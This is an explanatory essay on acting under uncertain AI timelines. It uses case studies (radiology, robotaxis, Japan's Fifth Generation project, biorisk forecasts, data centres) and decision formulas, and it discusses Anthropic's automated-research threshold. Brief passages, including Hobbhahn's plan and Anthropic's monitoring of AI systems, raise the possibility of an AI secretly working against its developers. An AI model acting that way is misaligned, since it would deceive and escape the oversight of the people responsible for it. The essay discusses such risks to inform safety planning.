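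Even an AI that read images perfectly would have left radiologists with work to do. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. One reader of the *Works in Progress* article objected that the rest included meals, teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists never perform, so the share for a typical radiologist must be higher. The objection is fair, but it matters less than one might expect. If AI had halved the time needed to interpret each image, a 36% share would mean 18% less work per case. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so total work would still have risen slightly (1.25 × 0.82 = 1.025). With a 60% share, it would have fallen by about an eighth.

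Forecasters in 2016 could have taken an outside view based on earlier technology in radiology. In 1998, American regulators approved software to help read mammograms, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of them. A study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer. The switch from film to digital images worked better. At one hospital in Vancouver, it nearly doubled radiologists' productivity on CT scans, but nobody lost their job. Across the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as faster results led doctors to order more scans.

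Two precedents are a very small reference class, and the neural networks of 2016 were far better than the software of 1998. Still, the precedents were a good reason to ask whether better image reading would reduce the demand for radiologists, and Hinton assumed that it would. His advice was also risky, because specialist training in radiology takes five or six years and a country that stopped it would need years to recover. Given what people knew at the time, it was bad advice. Hinton made the common mistake of treating one task as the whole job, though he expressed it vividly, comparing radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not looked down.

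AI is now common in radiology, mostly as an assistant. By one 2024 estimate, 48% of American radiologists used it. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) summarises a vendor's finding that hospitals buy it to handle more scans, not to replace radiologists. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) reports that it has not yet made the workload manageable, partly because the tools need so much checking.

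*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which showing AI predictions to professional radiologists did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both came partly from the same image.

The law partly protects radiologists' jobs. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The head of New York City's public hospitals has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", a claim that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes. If he is right, a change in the rules could make Hinton's forecast come true some years late. A student who enters the field in 2026 will still be working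 in the 2050s, and the past ten years are weak evidence about what the field will be like then.

### Driverless cars

Car companies set their own dates and spent money to meet them, so their spending decisions were tied more closely to the forecast. In 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021. In 2018 Waymo, Google's sister company, agreed to buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless taxis. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road within about a year.

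In 2022, Ford stopped funding Argo AI, the driverless-car company it owned jointly with Volkswagen, and wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo kept going, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). It had just suspended freeway trips after several cars drove into a construction closure.

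Driverless taxis therefore did work, but several years later than Ford expected. The delay cost Ford more than it cost Waymo, whose owner could afford to wait. That doesn't make Ford's original investment foolish, since a company that expected driverless cars in 2026 might also have started in 2016. Other things also went wrong. Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the companies had been competing for investors, who reward early dates.

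Public transport planners were more careful. Erick Guerra, a planning researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed planners in the largest American metropolitan areas for *Planning for Cars That Drive Themselves* (2016). They were following the development of self-driving cars but had mostly left them out of their long-range plans because the effects were so uncertain.

Voters may have been less careful in Nashville, which held a referendum in 2018 on a $5.4 billion plan for light rail and buses. Some opponents argued that driverless cars would soon make rail obsolete. Opponents also attacked the plan's cost, and the mayor who had championed it resigned two months before the vote. The plan lost by nearly two to one, though nobody knows how many votes the argument about driverless cars changed. The city approved a different transit plan in 2024, so if that argument was decisive,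 it delayed the investment by six years.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The machines were supposed to reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. The plan was to write knowledge as logical statements and build special hardware with many processors to draw conclusions from them in parallel. The government spent more than ¥50 billion, then about $400 million.

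By 1992 the researchers had built such machines, including one with 512 processors, and had written an operating system and programming languages for them. The machines could not hold a conversation or translate reliably, and ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that few people wanted specialised machines. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

The project was wrong about the method as well as the date. AI now understands speech and translates well, roughly thirty years after the project's deadline, but it learned to do so from huge amounts of text and audio rather than from logical rules. Another ten years of funding for the same approach would probably not have helped. Judged as research, the project was a modest gamble, spending about $40 million a year on a method that many experts then took seriously, and it trained a generation of Japanese computer scientists.

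The forecast had a clearer effect on public spending abroad. *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, warned Americans that Japan might come to dominate computing. Britain set up the £350 million Alvey programme largely in response to the Japanese plan. The American military began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. Its managers had military aims of their own and used Japan partly as an argument for money they already wanted. It is much harder to say whether the forecast made spending worse, since both countries had good reasons to fund computer science anyway.

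### A biological test passed years early

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

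Most respondents did not expect AI to match the best team on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, when Williams and colleagues had the test run on existing models.

An error of five years or more could matter a great deal to anyone scheduling safeguards. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives experts' estimates for a world in which AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk is 1.25%. It falls to 0.4% if AI companies prevent users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On those figures, each year without the safeguards adds 0.85 percentage points of risk.

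There is no good evidence that anyone postponed safeguards because a forecast predicted that advanced AI was far off. At least one company, Anthropic, relied on its own tests rather than on forecasts. In May 2025 it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

The experts' warning also had less effect on later forecasts than their numbers implied. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 superforecasters and experts about the risk of such an outbreak in 2028. AI had passed the virology test by then, and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, but the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two groups were made up differently, which may explain some of this. Respondents may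 also not have heard about the test result, or may have decided that the test mattered less than the first group had thought.

There was soon good reason to think it mattered less. The same 77 people predicted the outcome of a randomised trial, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them had the internet, and half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

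| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These percentages represent about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. The result is still hard to reconcile with the forecasts, because even the highest plausible true success rate in the AI group, about 13%, is less than half the median forecast.

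In the same field, forecasters predicted AI progress on a written test too late and practical help for beginners too soon. A planner who had corrected for the first error by moving every date earlier would have made the second one worse. The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, made the largest errors. Superforecasters came closest, perhaps because the caution that had made their AI benchmark forecasts less accurate suited a question where little happened, though the groups were too small to be sure.

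### Schools and ChatGPT

New York City's education department, which runs the largest school system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices within about five weeks of its release in November 2022. The department reversed the decision in May 2023, and its chancellor, David Banks, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. That spring, UNESCO surveyed more than 450 schools and universities and found that fewer than 10% had policies or formal guidance on tools like ChatGPT.

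Schools had some warning, because GPT-3 could write passable short essays in 2020. Most of them probably had no forecast at all, rather than one with a wrong date. Few people outside AI were discussing the question, and a head teacher dealing with a pandemic had more urgent problems. The block on ChatGPT was a weak measure, since students could use it at home, but it did little harm and took only months to undo. The more lasting problem was that teachers had to redesign homework and exams while students were already using the tool.

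### Studies and savings

Some people are now making personal decisions that assume AGI will arrive within a few years. *Fear of Super Intelligent AI Is Driving Harvard and MIT Students to Drop Out* (Forbes, 2025) describes Alice Blair, who left MIT because she thought she might not live to graduate, and went to work for an AI safety organisation. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (The Atlantic, 2025), Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he does not save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to last that long.

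By their own accounts, these people changed their decisions because of the forecast. But journalists look for striking examples, and there is no good count of how many people have done the same. Students also leave university for jobs and start-ups they would have wanted whatever they believed about AGI. In the radiology surveys, far more students said that AI had worried them than said it had changed their plans.

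Some of these decisions are also harder to reverse than others if the date is wrong. A student on leave can often return, but savings are harder to replace. If a 30-year-old stops saving $10,000 a year for five years, and investments earn 5% a year after inflation, she will be about $240,000 poorer at 65 than if she had kept saving, but she will have $50,000 to spend in her early thirties. That might be reasonable for someone nearly certain of catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, she has an 80% chance of ending up $240,000 poorer.

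Whether to save or spend depends at least as much on what someone expects to follow AGI as on when they expect it to arrive. Someone who expects AGI soon, but thinks it will take her job and leave the economy intact, has a reason to save more.

### Data centres as a bet on dates

Investors in data centres have much more money at stake, and timing matters to them because AI chips lose their value quickly. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre whose chips stay useful for five years, and customers would pay $3 billion a year after running costs. The company receives $15 billion if the customers come at once, but only $9 billion if they come two years late, so it loses $1 billion even though it was right that they would come. A railway company that built too early could wait for customers, because track lasts for decades.

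Investments in data centres are bets on demand for AI, but not necessarily on AGI. AI that still can't do most jobs already brings in fast-growing revenue, and that growth alone could justify building many data centres. The companies do not publish what they would have built if they had expected AGI ten years later, so the effect of AGI forecasts on their spending is very hard to measure.

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors doubted that companies could keep financing the construction and that it would pay off, and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow it down. Because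 investors had several worries at once, the fall does not prove that hype always fades, though people who hold that view could easily take it as proof.

Only the doubt about returns has much to do with how useful AI will be and how soon. On the same day, METR published the assessment of Anthropic that led several forecasters to move their dates earlier. The two reactions are compatible, because AI can improve faster than expected while the companies that paid for it earn less than their shareholders hoped.

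## How can people plan when forecasts disagree?

Most people who plan for advanced AI have to act before they know when it will arrive, much as companies that build data centres have to commit money before anyone knows when the customers will come. Forecasts range from 2027 to the 2050s and beyond. But planners whose forecasts differ by years may still need to be ready at almost the same time, because the best time to be ready also depends on how bad it would be to be early or late.

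### The best date to be ready

Suppose a hospital network wants to protect its computers against attacks by highly capable AI. If the protection is ready before such AI exists, each year of waiting costs *E*, mostly in money and staff time that the hospitals could have used elsewhere. If the AI comes first, each year without protection costs *L*. The network should be ready on the date when:

chance that the AI already exists = *E* / (*E* + *L*)

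Postponing the work by one more month saves the network a month of *E* if the AI has not arrived, but adds a month of *L* if it has. Postponing is worthwhile until the expected saving equals the expected loss. When *L* is nine times *E*, this happens at a 10% chance of arrival, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. The network should therefore be ready by the 10th percentile of its forecast. The median is the right target only if *L* equals *E*.

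The table applies this to Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August 2026 forecasts for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers.

| Cost of a late year compared with an early year | Chance of arrival at the best date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine times as much | 10% | January 2027 | June 2027 | 5 months |
| The same | 50% | November 2027 | January 2030 | 26 months |
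| One ninth as much | 90% | April 2030 | October 2070 | 40 years |

Their medians are more than two years apart, but if being late would do great harm, they should be ready within five months of each other. They disagree mostly about how long AI could take if progress goes badly. Someone guarding against an early arrival can mostly ignore that disagreement, but it matters a great deal when acting too early is the worse mistake. A country that considered closing its radiology schools in 2016 was in that position, and should have waited until long after the median date.

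People who expect AGI much later also end up with a target date earlier than their median. The median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s. If each year of being ready too late is four times as bad as each year of being ready too early, someone with those views should aim to be ready in 2039.

These are the dates to be ready by, so the work has to start earlier. Under Kokotajlo's August forecast, a year-long preparation with the nine-to-one cost ratio should have begun in January 2026.

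People also disagree about the cost ratio. A common argument for preparing early is that if AI arrives late, the money will still have bought useful things such as trained staff and better tests. Sarma and colleagues also present the opposing case, that badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hinder open-source developers and hold back defensive uses of AI, and that nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. They point out that planners easily underweight these costs because they are spread out and delayed, while the harm from being unprepared is vivid. A planner may therefore overestimate *L*/*E*. If the true ratio is four instead of nine, the target moves from the 10th percentile to the 20th.

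### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts ten years of lateness as ten times as bad as one, but some harms don't grow with the delay. If thieves copy an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), improving security a week later doesn't undo the theft. Suppose being caught unprepared costs a single large amount, *C*, however late the preparation is. The planner should be ready once the chance of the event in the coming year, given that it has not happened yet, reaches *E*/*C*. If staying ready costs $10 million a year and being caught costs $1 billion, the threshold is 1% a year. Someone who puts the yearly chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% should both be ready now.

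Sarma and colleagues also object to planning around the worst case because the same reasoning can justify almost any expense if *C* is large enough. A planner who uses this reasoning should ask whether the preparation would prevent the loss. If $10 million a year buys protection that fails half the time, the threshold doubles to 2%.

Planners learn more as time passes, but waiting for better evidence is sensible only when little can go wrong in the meantime. Suppose a preparation costs $10 million and has a 30% chance of ever being needed, and a year of waiting will show whether it is. Needing it before it is in place costs $100 million. If the chance of that happening during the year is 2%, waiting costs 2% × $100 million + 28% × $10 million, or $4.8 million on average, which is less than the $10 million cost of acting now. If the chance is 10%, waiting costs $12 million on average, so acting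 now is better.

Some preparations also become outdated. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release. A test of dangerous abilities written in 2026 for models expected in 2030 would probably need rewriting before anyone used it. Hiring people who can write such tests is a better early investment than writing the tests.

### Should effort favour short timelines?

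The formula applies to one planner with one preparation. People who work on AI safety face a different choice, because they share the work with others and can divide their effort between preparing for an early arrival of AGI and a late one. Many of them argue for putting more effort into the early case than its probability alone would suggest. If AGI arrives in 2028, only people already working on the problem can help. If it arrives in 2045, far more people will have joined them, so one person's work today will matter less.

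A rough calculation illustrates this *leverage argument*. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives soon, with 1,000 people working on safety, and an 80% chance that it arrives later, with 10,000. Assume also that the value of one more person's work is inversely proportional to the number of people already working. Extra work is then worth 0.2 ÷ 1,000 for the early case and 0.8 ÷ 10,000 for the late case. Extra work for the early case is worth 2.5 times as much, so that case deserves priority even though it is only a quarter as likely.

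The reply is that a long timeline allows work that takes years to pay off, such as training researchers, founding institutions and doing basic science. If a year of teaching now leads to three extra years of other people's work before a late arrival, work for the late case becomes the better choice, because three is more than the early case's advantage of 2.5. Extra work may also come too late to help in the early case. If it is only half as likely to succeed there, the early case's advantage falls to 1.25.

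Whether to focus on early or late AGI depends on what a person can contribute and when. An engineer who can improve security at an AI company this month has a strong reason to focus on the early case. A first-year student may have almost nothing to offer if AGI arrives in 2028 but a great deal if it arrives in 2040. A group can prepare for both cases by dividing the work, as long as the same argument doesn't persuade all its members to focus on the same one.

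Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made a more modest request in his essay *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He considered AGI by about 2027 plausible enough to require a detailed plan, and thought existing plans were far too vague. He asked planners to assume that safety research would have no major breakthrough. At a minimum, he wanted companies to keep their model weights secure and to make sure the first AI to greatly speed up safety research was not secretly working against them. His request doesn't depend on the leverage argument, because someone who gives AGI by 2027 only a 10% chance can still agree that somebody should have a plan for it.

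A researcher can prepare for early AGI while believing that AGI will probably come late. If she chooses projects as if it were due in 2028, she should still report the probability she actually gives that date when someone asks. Otherwise, other people may treat her choice of work as evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### Plans for several futures

Some planners avoid choosing a probability by using *robust decision making*, a method that researchers at RAND developed for problems where experts disagree deeply. The planners test each option against many possible futures, look for one that does acceptably in most of them, and identify the conditions in which it fails.

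One way to compare options is by *regret*, the difference between a plan's cost and the cost of the best plan for the future that actually occurs. Suppose a government has three options, with these costs in arbitrary units:

| Plan | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2045 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start an emergency programme now | 10 | 40 | 35 |
| Wait | 100 | 5 | 90 |
| Build a small capacity now and expand it if necessary | 30 | 15 | 20 |

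The small capacity is not the best plan for either date, but it has the smallest regret. It also has the lowest average cost for anyone who puts the chance of the 2028 date between about 13% and 55%. People with very different forecasts could therefore agree on it.

This result depends on partial preparation being useful, so a compromise between two plans is not automatically robust. If the small capacity left the government with a cost of 70 in 2028 instead of 30, the small capacity's largest regret would be 60, and the emergency programme would be the safer choice. The small capacity would then have the lowest average cost only for someone who put the chance of the early date between 25% and 29%.

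Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track AI progress, and forums for international coordination. They consider these valuable whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it uses methods unlike today's. They say other plans, such as strict near-term safety requirements or a wait-and-see approach to jobs, make sense only if it arrives around certain dates. They acknowledge that many of their recommended preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines.

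People who expect AI to change society slowly reach some of the same recommendations by another route. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose *resilience*, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly, instead of relying on predicting and preventing each harm. Their proposals include:

- expertise in government, and requirements to report accidents and misuse;
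- protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test AI systems;
- stronger defences where attacks would land, such as finding and repairing software flaws before attackers use them;
- broader protection of institutions that AI could strain, including the press and the labour market.

In their later essay with Bommasani, they call resilience the most neglected defence. It works against AI from any developer. An AI company's restrictions apply only to its own models, whereas a law that makes DNA suppliers screen their orders also works against someone using a stolen model, or no AI at all.

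Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of limiting who may have powerful AI, because that would concentrate it in a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. People who fear superintelligence worry instead that a system able to outthink all the defenders would defeat any number of separate defences. Reporting rules and software repairs are useful on both views. But whether to restrict access depends on which danger is greater, and planners still have to judge that even if they favour robust plans.

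In his essay on the November forecasts, Mowshowitz writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than we would have if AGI arrived in 2027, or if it assumes AGI will arrive in 2027 and has no fallback. A safety law that takes effect in 2031 is a bad plan under the first condition if nothing else protects people before then. Someone who stops saving for retirement because they expect AGI soon has a bad plan under the second.

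The test is hard to pass. Mowshowitz says he has not seen a plan that could make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. If no such plan exists yet, a planner can pass the test only by finding one or gaining more time.

### Keeping options open

Planners can also invest now in the ability to act quickly later. Sarma and colleagues apply this to unemployment. Governments can wait for evidence of job losses before spending heavily on benefits and retraining, because wages and employment are measurable. But the systems that deliver this help take years to legislate and set up, so governments have to build them before the losses appear. If they never need the full programme, they will have paid only for the ability to start it quickly.

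Being able to change a plan is worth more when the forecast is likely to change. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder two years earlier. An organisation that had signed a five-year contract based on the December forecast would have been stuck with it, while one with a yearly contract could have adjusted. Organisations usually pay more for a yearly contract in exchange for this flexibility.

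Wanting to stay flexible is a poor reason to postpone everything, though. Research programmes and skilled workforces take years to develop, and Sarma and colleagues warn that starting and stopping them whenever forecasts change is expensive. They recommend steady support for such work regardless of when people expect advanced AI to arrive.

### Acting on capabilities instead of dates

Planners can also decide in advance what AI would have to do to make them act, and then watch for it. Sarma and colleagues prefer this to waiting for widespread use when the measures are meant to guard against dangerous abilities, since a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. They suggest reconsidering any plan based on a long timeline if AI completes several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

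A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of one month of work (167 hours), the horizon doubles every four months, and the response takes a year. The horizon would double three times in that year, so the trigger has to be one eighth of the dangerous level, or about 21 hours. METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody could tell with confidence whether AI had reached it. If the response took 18 months, the trigger would be about 7 hours. METR can measure that, but AI may already have passed it.

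Policy also did not change much after any one earlier milestone, such as AI passing professional exams or beating benchmarks that researchers had designed to last for years. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about their importance once AI reaches them, so Sarma and colleagues' own triggers lead only to a review. That is more realistic, but it gives governments more room to do nothing.

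### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has a trigger of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls a voluntary framework for addressing catastrophic risks. The version in force took effect on 8 July 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, often called "dramatic acceleration", has three conditions:

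1. Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. It compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
2. AI's automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
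3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Within about three months, people gave several different answers about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | The acceleration was below a factor of two |
| 2 November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
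| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already |
| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met it, with some uncertainty |
| 10 November | Anthropic's second amended prospectus | Anthropic had met it, judging by expected future models |

Some of these judgments are compatible. The report on Mythos 5.2 covers a single model, while the prospectus covers the company's overall pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic also leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra based her conclusion on METR's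 later assessment of the company, which covered progress up to October.

But more careful reading would not fully settle the dispute, because the 95% interval for Anthropic's acceleration in that assessment ran from 1.5 to 2.8, on both sides of the threshold. A rule that changes the company's obligations at exactly 2 needs a much more precise measurement than anyone has.

The words "or expects" make the trigger depend on a forecast, which a capability trigger is supposed to avoid. They also let Anthropic act sooner than if it waited for benchmark scores, which rise only after the research that raised them. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Outsiders can't check the forecast, because the filing doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and METR could not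 publish the company's forecasts for future models.

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Zinner reports that the company plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and risk reports with outside review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The threshold may still be useful because it led to a public dispute about evidence that the company might otherwise have discussed only in private.

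### A six-week delay

Anthropic did slow one part of its work that month. It delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

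Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of dangerous capabilities of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six-week delay. The team considers this estimate slightly too low. The effect is much smaller than the delay because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the company can keep finding better methods and use them when training starts.

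Lifland expects more from *waiting periods*, during which a company may not use a new model to develop the next ones. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day period. The team estimates that maintaining it throughout takeoff would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. If that applied to every model improvement from January 2027, the estimated delays would be about two months for the superhuman AI researcher and about three and a half to five months for the white-collar AI.

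All these figures are very uncertain. They come from modelling by the AI Futures Project, which in August rated the recent acceleration very unlikely. The difference between the policies is more believable than the exact number of days, because a pause in one stage of training leaves researchers free to use their best AI for everything else.

The delay could still be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive somewhere only two or three days later than they would have, because it gives Anthropic's security staff six more weeks before the new model exists. The value of that time depends on what they finish in it and on whether the danger comes from that model or another company's.

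*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI development but calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable. Amodei thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

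Forecasters disagree partly about how long preparation takes. Lifland's team thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and that learning how to align superintelligence will take more than a year or two. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland's team is right about how long the work will take, the United States can't gain enough time by slowing down until its lead is gone, whether AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2027 or 2035.
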